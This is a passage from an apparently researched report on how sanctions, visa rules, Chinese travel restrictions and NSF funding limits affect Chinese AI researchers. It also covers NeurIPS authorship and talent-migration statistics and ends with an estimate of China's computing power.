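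CAST's position could still influence researchers who were not applying to it for anything. The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept that position despite the apology. A Chinese scientist who had served as an area chair told the magazine that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided, partly because his co-authors worked in different regions, institutions and companies and faced different pressures. Both accounts are anonymous and date from the most heated weeks of the dispute, before the May deadline, when researchers had to decide.

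The CCF's threat was potentially more serious than CAST's measures because of how universities use the CCF's ranks. NeurIPS met the CCF's main demand within two days, and the CCF does not seem to have carried out the threat. In June, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's page *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)* still listed NeurIPS in rank A, with its May deadlines. This is weak evidence, since departments do not always update such pages promptly.

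The number of Chinese submissions in May would be the best measure of the boycott, but no count by country seems to have been published. Attendance figures can't exist before the meeting opens on 6 December.

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gives some idea of how Chinese authors respond to pressure from their own institutions. The CCF lowered it from rank A to rank B for reasons unrelated to sanctions, but Chinese authors still sent more than 4,000 papers to its August 2026 meeting in Bremen, over 60% of the total. 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* concludes that people may have overestimated the influence of CCF ranks. This conclusion is weakened by the fact that IJCAI normally closes submissions in January, so many authors may have submitted before they heard about the downgrade. Authors may also care less about a lower rank than about appearing disloyal.

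The Bremen figures show more clearly that Chinese authors can have many papers at a conference even when few of them attend. IJCAI accepted 541 Chinese papers, roughly 55% of the total if the site's figures for the four largest subject areas are representative. But only 669 people from China registered, 26% of participants, and the site's reporter saw far fewer in the halls, mainly because German consular officials had refused visas. China had about 1.2 registrations per accepted paper and the rest of the world about four, though the many local German participants inflate the second figure.

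### Chinese venues as an alternative

The dispute strengthened an old argument that China should have leading conferences of its own. Within about two weeks, CAST and other national bodies approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences to discuss making the events more competitive, a scientist involved in one such conference told The Wire China. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS 2026 organising committee, wrote on the social network Xiaohongshu that Chinese researchers "cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others".

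China has enough authors and reviewers to fill a large conference, and its scientific bodies can decide that papers there count for promotion. It is harder to persuade researchers elsewhere to submit. A young scientist in Toronto or Zurich gains little from a venue that local hiring committees do not know, and without foreign authors the conference would give Chinese researchers less international contact than NeurIPS does. A successful Chinese venue could therefore make them more independent of American organisers but also more separate from foreign colleagues. So far, there is evidence only of meetings about such venues, and none has replaced NeurIPS.

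Existing conferences can also adapt. 雷峰网 reports that IJCAI's organisers, who will meet in Kyoto in 2027, are considering programme changes that would help more Chinese participants attend. The NeurIPS 2026 organising committee includes researchers from Peking University and the financial technology company Ant Group.

Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy, a prominent Beijing institute, evidently did not feel bound to stay away from the Sydney meeting, where he is an invited speaker. He is due to speak on the morning of 8 December about how AI systems can learn from experience in industry. According to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), no one employed by a mainland Chinese university or research institute had previously given an invited talk at the main NeurIPS venue. Lidong Zhou spoke in 2024, but worked for Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, and Jie Tang of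 Tsinghua University took part in a panel in 2023.

### Was it only a clerical error?

NeurIPS's claim that it made a mistake is believable. The search tool is the obvious page for someone checking OFAC's sanctions, so a lawyer or organiser could easily have linked to it without thinking about the milder lists. The organisers had little reason to exclude Huawei deliberately and much to lose by doing so. NeurIPS's other errors also look more like carelessness than a plan. Even the corrected text places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury, and the current handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) repeats the confusion by sending authors to "U.S. State Department Guidelines".

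The wrong link was only part of the problem, because the original text referred to "sanctioned institutions" without limiting the phrase to the SDN list. Even a reader who never clicked the link would have thought the ban was broad. Like the IEEE in 2019, NeurIPS announced a restriction before establishing that the law required it, and restricted too much. The risk of fines makes such errors likely to recur. Yasser Roudi, a professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS could at least have said whether it had asked OFAC for a waiver.

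Chinese researchers were unusually well placed to get the mistake corrected. Estimates of their presence at NeurIPS vary with how they are counted. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* puts mainland institutions at 12% to 15% of accepted papers, while according to an analysis cited by The Wire China, China overtook the United States in 2025. Even on the lower estimate, NeurIPS would have lost thousands of authors and many of its reviewers in a full boycott. Critics outside China also pressed the organisers, and the lawyers might have noticed the error anyway, so it is impossible to say how much the boycott achieved. Researchers from a smaller country could not have made the same threat. Roudi, who was born in Iran, has never attended NeurIPS, partly because US visas are so hard to get.

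The broad rule probably didn't stop any Chinese researcher from submitting a paper, because NeurIPS withdrew it well before the deadline. CAST's measures outlasted the rule and applied to scholars throughout China, including the great majority whose employers were not on any American list. If many researchers did stay away in May, Chinese retaliation and the fear of it kept more of them out than US sanctions law did. But CAST would probably not have acted without the American mistake, so both sides share responsibility.

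The 2026 settlement is also less secure than the 2019 one. The IEEE had an answer from the department that wrote the rules, whereas NeurIPS has relied on its own reading of OFAC's requirements. If the Treasury put a large Chinese AI laboratory on the SDN list, NeurIPS would have to refuse that laboratory's papers under its current policy, even if the rules on publishing stayed the same. American non-profits also run ICML and ICLR, the other two leading machine-learning conferences, so the laboratory's researchers could lose access to all three at once.

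## Visas, travel bans and limits on joint research

A Chinese researcher whose paper is accepted at a leading conference still needs permission to enter the host country and, in some jobs, permission to leave China. Export controls have little to do with either decision. Consular officers grant or refuse visas under immigration law, and Chinese officials restrict travel under rules meant to keep technology and talent in China. Joint research with Americans increasingly depends on the agencies that fund American science.

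### Who can get a US visa

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued on 29 May 2020, is the US visa rule aimed most directly at Chinese scientists. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US* explains that it suspends entry for certain Chinese citizens who want to study or do research on an F visa (for students) or a J visa (for exchange visitors). It exempts undergraduates but applies to graduate students and researchers with past or present ties to an organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of making civilian science serve the armed forces.

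The State Department has not published a list of these organisations, so many applicants do not learn that theirs is included until a consulate refuses them a visa. *Students hit out at US visa refusals* (Zhu, 2021) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the proclamation could block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, about a fifth of new Chinese enrolments in American graduate programmes in science and engineering. The estimate assumes that the proclamation covers 11 civilian universities on the Entity List. One refusal slip that China Daily obtained gives the applicant's attendance at the Harbin Institute of Technology as the reason.

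Official figures are old and incomplete. The State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas by 8 September 2020, according to a spokeswoman quoted by The Express Tribune. The PIE News reports that consular officers refused 1,964 visas under the proclamation in fiscal year 2021 and that only 47 applicants later overcame the refusal. The immigration lawyer behind Law and Border notes that President Biden kept the proclamation in force and that the 2022 statistics obscure the number of refusals. The 2021 figure is below the Georgetown estimate, but US consulates in China handled few student visas until May of that year because of the pandemic, and some students from the affected universities probably never applied.

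The proclamation does not apply to the B-1 visa, which people use for short business trips, including conferences. A doctoral student at Beihang University can therefore apply to attend a four-day meeting in San Diego, but not to spend a year in a laboratory there. The consular officer may still refuse if the student does not seem likely to go home, or may order a security check because the research is in a sensitive field. A check can take months, so the student may miss the conference. Officers must also refuse anyone they reasonably believe is coming to break US export law, so export controls affect some visa decisions. The State Department publishes refusal rates for visitor visas by nationality but not by the purpose of the trip, so the number of Chinese AI researchers it has kept away from conferences is unknown.

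In May 2025 the State Department stopped scheduling interviews for student visas worldwide. During the pause, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would revoke the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party ties or in critical fields, and would examine all future applications from mainland China and Hong Kong more closely. Interview scheduling resumed in June, and the department told applicants to make their social media accounts public. Nearly 280,000 Chinese students were in the country, according to the American broadcaster GPB. In August Trump said he would let in 600,000, so students had little idea which policy to expect.

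Other changes affect people who want to stay longer. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 charge, initially for a year, on new H-1B visa petitions for workers abroad. American companies hire many foreign engineers on these visas. AIP's science policy newsletter *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reported new restrictions on how long foreign students can stay. The government had earlier proposed making students ask for an extension after four years, which is less time than many doctorates take.

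Chinese applicants received 46% fewer F-1 student visas in May to August 2025 than in the same months of 2017, according to a count by the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Dramatic decline in visas issued to Chinese and Indian students under Trump* (2026). The count covers visas issued, so the drop includes students who chose another country or stayed at home as well as those who were refused. The pandemic and Proclamation 10043 also came between those two years. Visas for Indians fell by 60%, although no similar proclamation applies to them, which suggests that measures affecting all foreign students, such as the interview pause, contributed substantially to the decline. Across all nationalities, the United States issued 11% fewer visas, excluding tourist visas, in January to August 2025 than a year earlier,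 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University, and blamed fear of scrutiny. Neither university was on the main US lists at the time, so if the professor is right, the rules deter people they do not cover. But graduates of both universities also have much better job options in China than they did ten years ago.

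### Where the conferences met

In 2025 two of the four best-known general AI conferences had their main meeting in the United States. In 2026 none did. (AAAI is the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.)

| Conference | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | San Diego, with a second site in Mexico City | Sydney, with smaller meetings in Paris and Atlanta |
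| ICML | Vancouver | Seoul |
| ICLR | Singapore | Rio de Janeiro |
| AAAI | Philadelphia | Singapore |

Visas are only part of the reason AI conferences meet outside the United States. Organisers also like to move between continents, and they book halls years in advance. ICLR had already met in Rwanda and Austria. But when NeurIPS announced its Mexico City site, it cited visa problems at earlier meetings as well as growing attendance, and AAAI met outside North America for the first time in 2026.

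Moving a conference out of the United States helps Chinese researchers most when it goes to Singapore, which they have been able to visit without a visa since February 2024. They need visas for Australia and France, and German officials refused visas to many who wanted to attend IJCAI in Bremen in August 2026. A year earlier, IJCAI met in Montreal and held a second event in Guangzhou, where Chinese authors could present without leaving China.

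The small Atlanta meeting is useful to Chinese students already at American universities, who may have trouble returning if they travel abroad. They can legally stay after the visas in their passports expire, but need new ones to re-enter the country. A Beihang graduate with an expired visa who flew to Sydney could be refused a new one under Proclamation 10043 and might then be unable to finish a doctorate in California.

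Conferences also let authors take part remotely. In 2026, ICML allowed accepted papers to appear in its proceedings without an in-person presentation, and NeurIPS puts recorded talks online. Remote authors still get the publication, which is what Chinese universities count, but they miss the conversations and job interviews.

### Permission to leave China

Holding a conference in a convenient city does not help researchers whom Beijing will not let travel. Travel restrictions on private-sector AI staff have become stricter since early 2025, but most of what is known comes from unnamed sources, and the Chinese government published no order. Citing such sources, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Soon afterwards, the technology publication The Information, also citing unnamed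 sources, reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports.

Bloomberg has since described a more formal system. According to InternetUA's summary of its reporting, the authorities have restricted foreign travel by top AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of 2026. On 28 September Bloomberg added that officials had recently told well-known start-up founders and the heads of strategically important companies about wider restrictions. The spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. Two of Bloomberg's sources said officials had already told several specialists about this requirement.

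The Taiwanese site Newtalk includes Bloomberg's caveats that the measures do not forbid all travel and that it is unclear whether they cover the family of every restricted specialist. Many outlets repeated the story without independently confirming it. It is still credible because the measures extend a practice that Beijing has long applied to executives of state companies and to scientists in sensitive fields. Officials also had a recent reason to worry after Meta bought the Chinese-founded AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced it to undo.

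The new exit rules are much better documented because the State Council, China's cabinet, published them in July 2026. Since 15 September, officials have been able to stop a citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that could endanger China's industrial or technological security. The Japanese news agency Kyodo, as relayed by the Thai site RYT9, reported that the rules are aimed at executives and engineers, including Chinese citizens who work for foreign companies, and that it is not yet known how officials will enforce them.

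China's own export controls can stop a researcher from leaving the country. If the Commerce Ministry adopts its October draft, which would ban or restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, more kinds of technical knowledge will fall under the rules that can lead to an exit ban. An engineer who explained an unpublished training method to a foreign colleague might then risk one.

These measures mainly affect senior people at companies, the people foreign researchers most want to meet. Nothing in the reports suggests that ordinary doctoral students need special approval. According to Bloomberg's article, the policy could backfire, since ambitious young specialists may decide to go abroad before they are important enough for the government to stop them.

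### The National Science Foundation's ban

Researchers who cannot meet can still work together online, but American funders have begun to restrict that too. The National Science Foundation (NSF) provides about a quarter of federal money for basic research at American universities, and a larger share in computer science. On 8 July 2026 it announced that it would bar researchers it funds from working with organisations on certain US government lists.

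NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* bars anyone from spending NSF money on research with a listed organisation or its employees. The leading researchers on an NSF award also may not hold a position at a listed organisation or accept research support from one while the award lasts, even for unrelated work. When they apply for a grant, they and their university must certify that they comply.

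The lists come from several departments and include the Entity List and the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, so the ban would cover employees of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as well as many academics. *General Research Security Requirements*, staff guidance from the American university RPI, names Beihang and the Harbin Institute of Technology among its examples. Inside Higher Ed's *NSF Won’t Fund Research Involving Chinese Scientists* (2026) adds Nanjing University and the University of Science and Technology of China.

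The table shows how the planned ban would apply to an American professor with an NSF grant.

| Activity | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Writing up NSF-funded work with a Tencent employee | No |
| NSF-funded work with a visiting scholar whom Beihang still employs | No |
| NSF-funded work with a doctoral student who graduated from Beihang and has no job there | Yes |
| Work with Beihang on a project that neither NSF nor Beihang pays for | Apparently yes |
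| A part-time post at Beihang | No |
| Discussing NSF-funded work with a Beihang researcher at a conference | Unclear |

The NSF's ban on collaboration with listed Chinese institutions applies only to research the NSF funds. In mid-July, the Chinese medical site 丁香园 found that several of China's strongest universities (Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Zhejiang) were not on the lists under their own names. *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (Mervis, 2026), in Science magazine, therefore overstates the ban when it describes it as covering work between every NSF-funded scientist and nearly all Chinese research institutions. But the lists can grow quickly. On 23 July the Pentagon added Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong to its list of institutions that it associates with "problematic activities", according to China Daily's *US urged to end research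 cooperation curbs* (2026). Of the 130 institutions on that list, 88 are Chinese.

Until now NSF has weighed risks project by project. In 2024 it introduced a review called TRUST (Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency), meant to reduce the risk of espionage while preserving useful work with China. Rebecca Keiser, then its head of research security, warned against being "fixated on achieving zero risk". The new policy would treat a mathematician's project with a listed university the same as a project on missile guidance.

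NSF tied the start of the ban to new grant guidance, due in the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026. Early reports said the ban would start on 1 October. But according to FASEB (2026), a federation of biology societies, NSF published a second draft of the guidance on 28 October and took comments until 27 November. The ban on grant-funded work therefore seems not to have started by the end of November. The law firm Steptoe says in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* that it is unclear whether the ban will apply to existing grants.

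### For and against the ban

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, has pressed for such a rule for years. *Moolenaar* (Select Committee on China, 2026) argues that taxpayers should not pay for work with organisations that the government considers security risks or human rights abusers. The committee's investigators found federally funded projects involving listed organisations, and the committee says most American universities declined to stop them voluntarily. Moolenaar's *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026) would extend the prohibition to all federal research money. NSF says its existing safeguards are not enough and that following the Defense Department's rules will simplify compliance.

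University administrators' first objection is that NSF has not defined "collaboration". According to 观察者网, a Chinese news site, research advocates want to know whether it includes conference talks or papers whose coauthors worked separately. RPI advises its staff to assume that it includes writing papers together and sharing unpublished results or software. Steptoe warns that a university that certifies compliance recklessly could be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. The University of Kentucky received $37.3 million from NSF in fiscal 2026, according to its research office, so a cautious administrator has good reason to discourage even permitted work.

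胡 (2026) argues in *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作*, a commentary in China's Science and Technology Daily, that NSF is stretching the Entity List and the military companies list beyond their purpose, because neither list forbids joint research and the EAR exclude published basic research. The description of the law is right, but NSF does not need export-control powers to decide what its own grants pay for. The commentary's warning about a chilling effect is more convincing. Ren Mengye of New York University told The Wire China in April, three months before NSF's letter, that colleagues already worried about giving a talk at a Chinese university.

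Supporters and critics disagree mainly about what researchers gain from collaboration beyond what they can read in the published paper. Researchers at a listed university can read the results of NSF-funded work whether or not they took part. Without collaboration, they would lose the informal knowledge gained by working together, such as why an experiment failed, and supporters want to deny them that knowledge. But Americans learn from Chinese partners in the same way. The Stanford physicist Steven Kivelson says in China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) that Chinese laboratories lead the world in much of the experimental work on quantum materials, and that losing direct contact with them would harm Kivelson's own research.

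Kivelson was objecting to a broader proposal that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published in May 2026. It would restrict federally funded collaboration with all of China, including universities such as Tsinghua that are on none of the lists. Congress has blocked the proposal until 11 December, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026). NSF had planned to align its guidance with the proposal but has dropped that plan, van Deelen reports in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026). The 28 October draft no longer contains the aligning language, according to FASEB. NSF intends to wait for the final government-wide rules, but its ban on work with listed organisations does not depend on them.

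## What the record of papers and careers shows

Chinese researchers have far more papers at the best conferences than they did in 2022, so restrictions on chips, visas and joint work have probably not crippled Chinese AI research. In 2022, the year of the first chip controls, about 27% of the authors at NeurIPS worked in China. In 2025 it was 41%, more than in any other country.

This rules out a collapse in output, but researchers can publish more each year and still have less contact with colleagues abroad. Publications are a much poorer measure of that contact than of output.

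### Authors at NeurIPS

Both percentages come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the think tank's China centre published in September 2026. They set out to count "elite" researchers, meaning anyone with a paper accepted at NeurIPS. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced the careers of 10,280 of these authors, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article Ma wrote for the Washington Post.

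The study calls these authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, which overstates how select they are. Reviewers accepted about a quarter of the papers submitted in 2025, and the conference has more than doubled in size since 2022. Many of the authors are doctoral students with one good paper.

The career histories come from OpenReview, where authors submit papers and describe their own education and jobs, as Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. AI tools processed the histories and people checked the results. The data leave out the other 60% of authors, who may differ from those who filled in their profiles properly.

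The 2022 figures rest on a much smaller sample. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, drew 186 papers at random and looked up their 867 authors on LinkedIn and personal websites. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points. China has since gained 14 points and the United States has lost 12, so sampling error cannot explain the reversal, though the change of data source may have exaggerated or reduced it a little.

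The table adds 2019 figures from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The last column covers only authors with a first degree from China, the stand-in for Chinese origin in all three editions.

| NeurIPS | Authors working in the US | Authors working in China | Authors with a Chinese first degree who work in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | 37% |
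| 2022 | 46% | 27% | 57% |
| 2025 | 34% | 41% | 69% |

For 2022, Sheehan and Zhuang give 42% for the United States and 28% for China, a discrepancy well inside the margin of error.

American shares fell even though the number of authors working in the United States rose from roughly 5,800 in 2022 to 8,800 in 2025. The number working in China rose from about 3,400 to 10,400 over the same period. These figures are estimates for the whole conference, scaled up from the samples.

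China now leads by other counts too. In 2025, for the first time, more NeurIPS papers had lead authors based in China than in either America or Europe, according to The Economist. Given these figures, the estimate of 12% to 15% of papers from mainland institutions, which circulated during the March 2026 dispute over sanctions, looks far too low for the latest conference.

The order of the leading institutions depends on the method. The Carnegie study ranks Peking University first, Tsinghua second and South Korea's KAIST third, whereas Google led in 2022. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) uses the affiliations on every accepted paper instead of a sample of careers. According to KrASIA, it ranks Tsinghua first and Google second, followed by Peking University and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

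This evidence does not rule out harm from the chip controls. Most conference papers do not require a large training run, so a shortage of chips could hold back the biggest projects without reducing the number of papers. Researchers can also choose subjects that need less computing power, as many in China seem to have done. Without the controls, the Chinese share might have been even higher.

### All publications, and the most cited

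NeurIPS papers are a small part of the AI literature. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual statistical survey, counts about 258,000 English-language AI publications in 2024. China accounted for 17.8% of them, Europe for 11.1%, India for 7.6% and the United States for 7.3%. A paper with authors in two countries counts once for each.

The database had no country for 39% of the publications, a share that jumped in 2024, probably because the underlying records changed. If the unlabelled publications come from the same mix of countries as the rest, China's true share is about 29% and the American share 12%. The jump may explain much of the three-point fall in the American share that year.

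Citations are a rough measure of influence. Chinese publications received 20.6% of AI citations in 2024, and American ones received 12.6%. But China published well over twice as many papers, so the average American paper drew about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one.

The gap in the most-cited AI papers has narrowed quickly. The table shows how many of each year's top 100 had at least one author in each country.

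| Year of publication | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

Stanford HAI counts Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the Chinese column is low by that definition. The most recent list will also change as citations accumulate.

MacroPolo preferred conference papers to citations because survey articles attract citations easily, some authors agree to cite one another, and researchers tend to notice work from their own part of the world. It notes that citation-based studies generally credit China with a larger share than conference-based ones, especially when they include very many papers. For 2025, though, the conference figures are at least as favourable to China as the citation figures. Jin and colleagues also find that China's citation-weighted output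 rose sharply relative to America's.

### Thirty to one

In October 2026 a New York Times story seemed to suggest otherwise. The Straits Times reprint, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had made the opposite journey. A summary by the news agency IANS, *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), refers to one researcher making "the reverse move", which sounds like a count of people who changed country that year.

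The figure is from the Carnegie study, and it does not count moves in 2025. Ma and Yang compared how many authors had a first degree from China and worked in the United States with how many had a first degree from the United States and worked in China. Kaiming He, for example, graduated from Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and co-wrote one of the century's most cited papers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, and is now a professor at MIT. Their method counts someone like him as one Chinese-origin researcher in America, whether the move happened last year or a decade ago.

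The study's "net loss" of 1,729 researchers for China in 2025 also accumulated over several decades of migration. In a sample of 10,280 people, about 5,860 (57%) had first degrees from China and about 4,170 worked there. The difference is 1,690, which differs from 1,729 only because of rounding.

The ratio also depends on how many people each country educates. The sample has more than four times as many authors with Chinese first degrees as with American ones, so more would move from China to the United States than the other way even if both groups were equally likely to move. With that difference taken into account, an author educated in China was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an author educated in America was to work in China. Some of the few American-educated authors who went to China were probably Chinese citizens returning home after a bachelor's degree.

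Ma and Yang report that the ratio has fallen since 2022, when it was 46 to one. The change almost certainly depends on too few people to interpret. If the 2022 figure comes from MacroPolo's random sample, at most about 170 people in it had a Chinese first degree and worked abroad, so the sample could have included no more than three Americans in China. A fourth would have lowered the ratio to about 35 to one.

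Figures in the same study imply that about 97% of authors working in China in 2025 had taken their first degree there, while only about a third of those working in the United States had taken theirs in that country. American researchers work every day with people educated in China, India, South Korea and Europe, but a researcher in Beijing has very few colleagues who took their first degree abroad. China has introduced a visa for scientists and offers generous grants to attract foreigners, but few of the 2025 authors are foreigners who moved there, for reasons that have little to do with export controls.

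Stanford HAI tracks actual moves with figures from the data company Zeki. America's net gain of AI authors and inventors fell from about 325 a month at its peak in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025, averaged over twelve months. Zeki identifies talent only outside China, so the fall is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in particular. It does show that migration can slow this much while the number of foreigners already in the country hardly changes.

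### Those who left and those who never went

Sheehan and Zhuang followed individuals, which is a better test of whether Chinese researchers are going home. In 2025 they looked up the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese first degree and worked at American institutions. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term, so this group stayed at a similar rate to earlier ones.

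Yet the share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China rose from 37% to 69% over the same six years. Too few researchers returned to account for this, so the increase must come mainly from newer researchers who studied in China and stayed. Contact between the two countries is therefore declining as a new generation enters the field. The older group in America is largely intact and has friends and former classmates in China, but a smaller proportion of young researchers will form such ties.

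Only ten returned, but they are disproportionately important. One of them, Yang Zhilin, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Another founded a start-up, two took senior positions at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities.

Chinese laboratories can also do well with people who have never worked abroad. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, examined the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers, up to the V4 model of April 2026. More than half had never been affiliated with an institution outside China. Most of those who trained in the United States had returned home, and the length of their stay did not predict whether they returned.

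Ma and Yang offer two explanations for why more Chinese graduates stay. China's AI industry now has more good jobs, and US visa rules have become tighter, especially for graduate students in science. Their data cannot separate the two. South Korea, whose citizens face no equivalent of Proclamation 10043, keeps 77% of its researchers, and the United States keeps 89%. Countries with good universities and employers normally keep most of their graduates, and China's earlier rate was low, so its 69% is not in itself a sign of isolation. Still, a student who stays because they could not get a visa to attend Stanford counts toward that 69%, and in that case a contact with American research is lost.

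### Joint papers

Co-authorship is the most direct published evidence of contact. Researchers in China and the United States wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025), which uses Georgetown University data. However, a ten-year total doesn't show whether collaboration was rising or falling.

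WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think* reports that 141 of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS in 2025 had authors from both American and Chinese institutions, compared with 134 of 4,497 in 2024. (The total is lower than Carnegie's, probably because it leaves out special tracks, such as the one for datasets.) The number of joint papers rose by 5% while the conference grew by 18%, so their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, a change small enough to be chance. On this evidence, collaboration between the two countries has not collapsed.

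The level of collaboration between American and Chinese institutions is less certain than the trend. WIRED's reporter, Will Knight, had OpenAI's coding model write a script to search the author lists for these institutions, then checked as many results as possible by hand. A script like this will miss institutions it does not recognise. It may also misplace the foreign offices of multinationals, so that a paper by Tsinghua and Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counts as an American-Chinese collaboration even though its authors work in the same city.

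Knight also found that Meta's Llama models were a key part of 106 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and that Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 papers with American authors. Researchers in the two countries could do this work without contacting each other.

Research on science as a whole has found clearer damage from political tension. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others as US-China relations worsened between 2016 and 2019. Ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Many chose another English-speaking country instead. Scientists in China also began to cite American work much less, while American scientists cited Chinese work as much as before.

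Contrary to the aims of containment, Flynn and colleagues found no decline in the average productivity of researchers in China, but a fall of 2% to 6% among ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) reported a consistent result in *PNAS* after studying more than 113,000 American life scientists around the time the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Scientists who had worked with Chinese partners became less productive than those who had worked with partners elsewhere, particularly when the measure accounted for the papers' impact.

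Both studies end before the chip controls, and neither is about AI, where researchers post papers online immediately and share code freely. That openness may protect citation and borrowing better than in biology, but it does less for the movement of students. The studies show that contact can decline for years without an obvious fall in Chinese output. IJCAI's 2026 meeting in Bremen fits this pattern, as Chinese authors accounted for more than half of the papers but about a quarter of the registrations.

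### What the counts leave out

The laboratories that train the largest models publish less of what they know. Stanford HAI reports that companies working without outside partners wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 from 2024, even as industry's share of notable new models grew. Researchers who join the biggest technology firms also tend to publish less than those who stay in universities. Publication counts don't measure what Chinese researchers or American professors don't know about these laboratories' methods, such as how OpenAI prepares its training data.

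Some of the people who know these methods were educated in China. 凤凰网 cites a leaked list showing that half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, and an analysis by The Economist that found 15% of the contributors to GPT-5 had at least one Chinese degree. Their employers' confidentiality agreements forbid them to share what they learn. But a hint from an old classmate that an approach won't work can save a researcher weeks, and papers don't acknowledge such hints.

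A researcher named Li at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, calls this kind of knowledge "the tacit layer" and thinks it stops moving when people do. ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes Li as expecting students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs to become less mobile, while elite researchers and founders may still have the networks and money to cross borders. If so, a study of prominent authors will understate the loss, although Beijing's travel restrictions on senior company staff counter this by making them less mobile too.

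The record also lags behind changes in policy. An author at NeurIPS 2025 submitted the paper in May of that year and may have chosen where to take a doctorate in 2019 or 2020. Experts cited by IANS say that recent visa restrictions and cuts in research funding may not yet be visible. The $100,000 charge on H-1B petitions dates from September 2025, after the papers were submitted. Authors submitted their papers for the December 2026 conference two months after the sanctions dispute and two months before NSF announced its ban on work with listed institutions. A drop in Chinese authors there could therefore reflect the boycott, but the ban could not have caused a drop in joint papers. Students' decisions in 2025 or 2026 to give up on an American doctorate will not show up in where established researchers work, or whom they know, until about 2030.

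## How much computing power China has

The most detailed public estimate of China's computing power is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies and institutions could use the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100 chips, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. Its 90% range is 1.8 million to 4.8 million, and it is confident only of the order of magnitude. The estimate is uncertain partly because smugglers' sales are unpublished and the four large American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

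### Adding up the parts

The total has four parts, all in H100-equivalents.

| Source of chips | Central estimate | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sales estimates based on company accounts |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Production or shipment figures for each company |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | Simulation based on court cases and press reports |
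| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Simulation based on known data centres, with an allowance for unknown ones |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | Sum |

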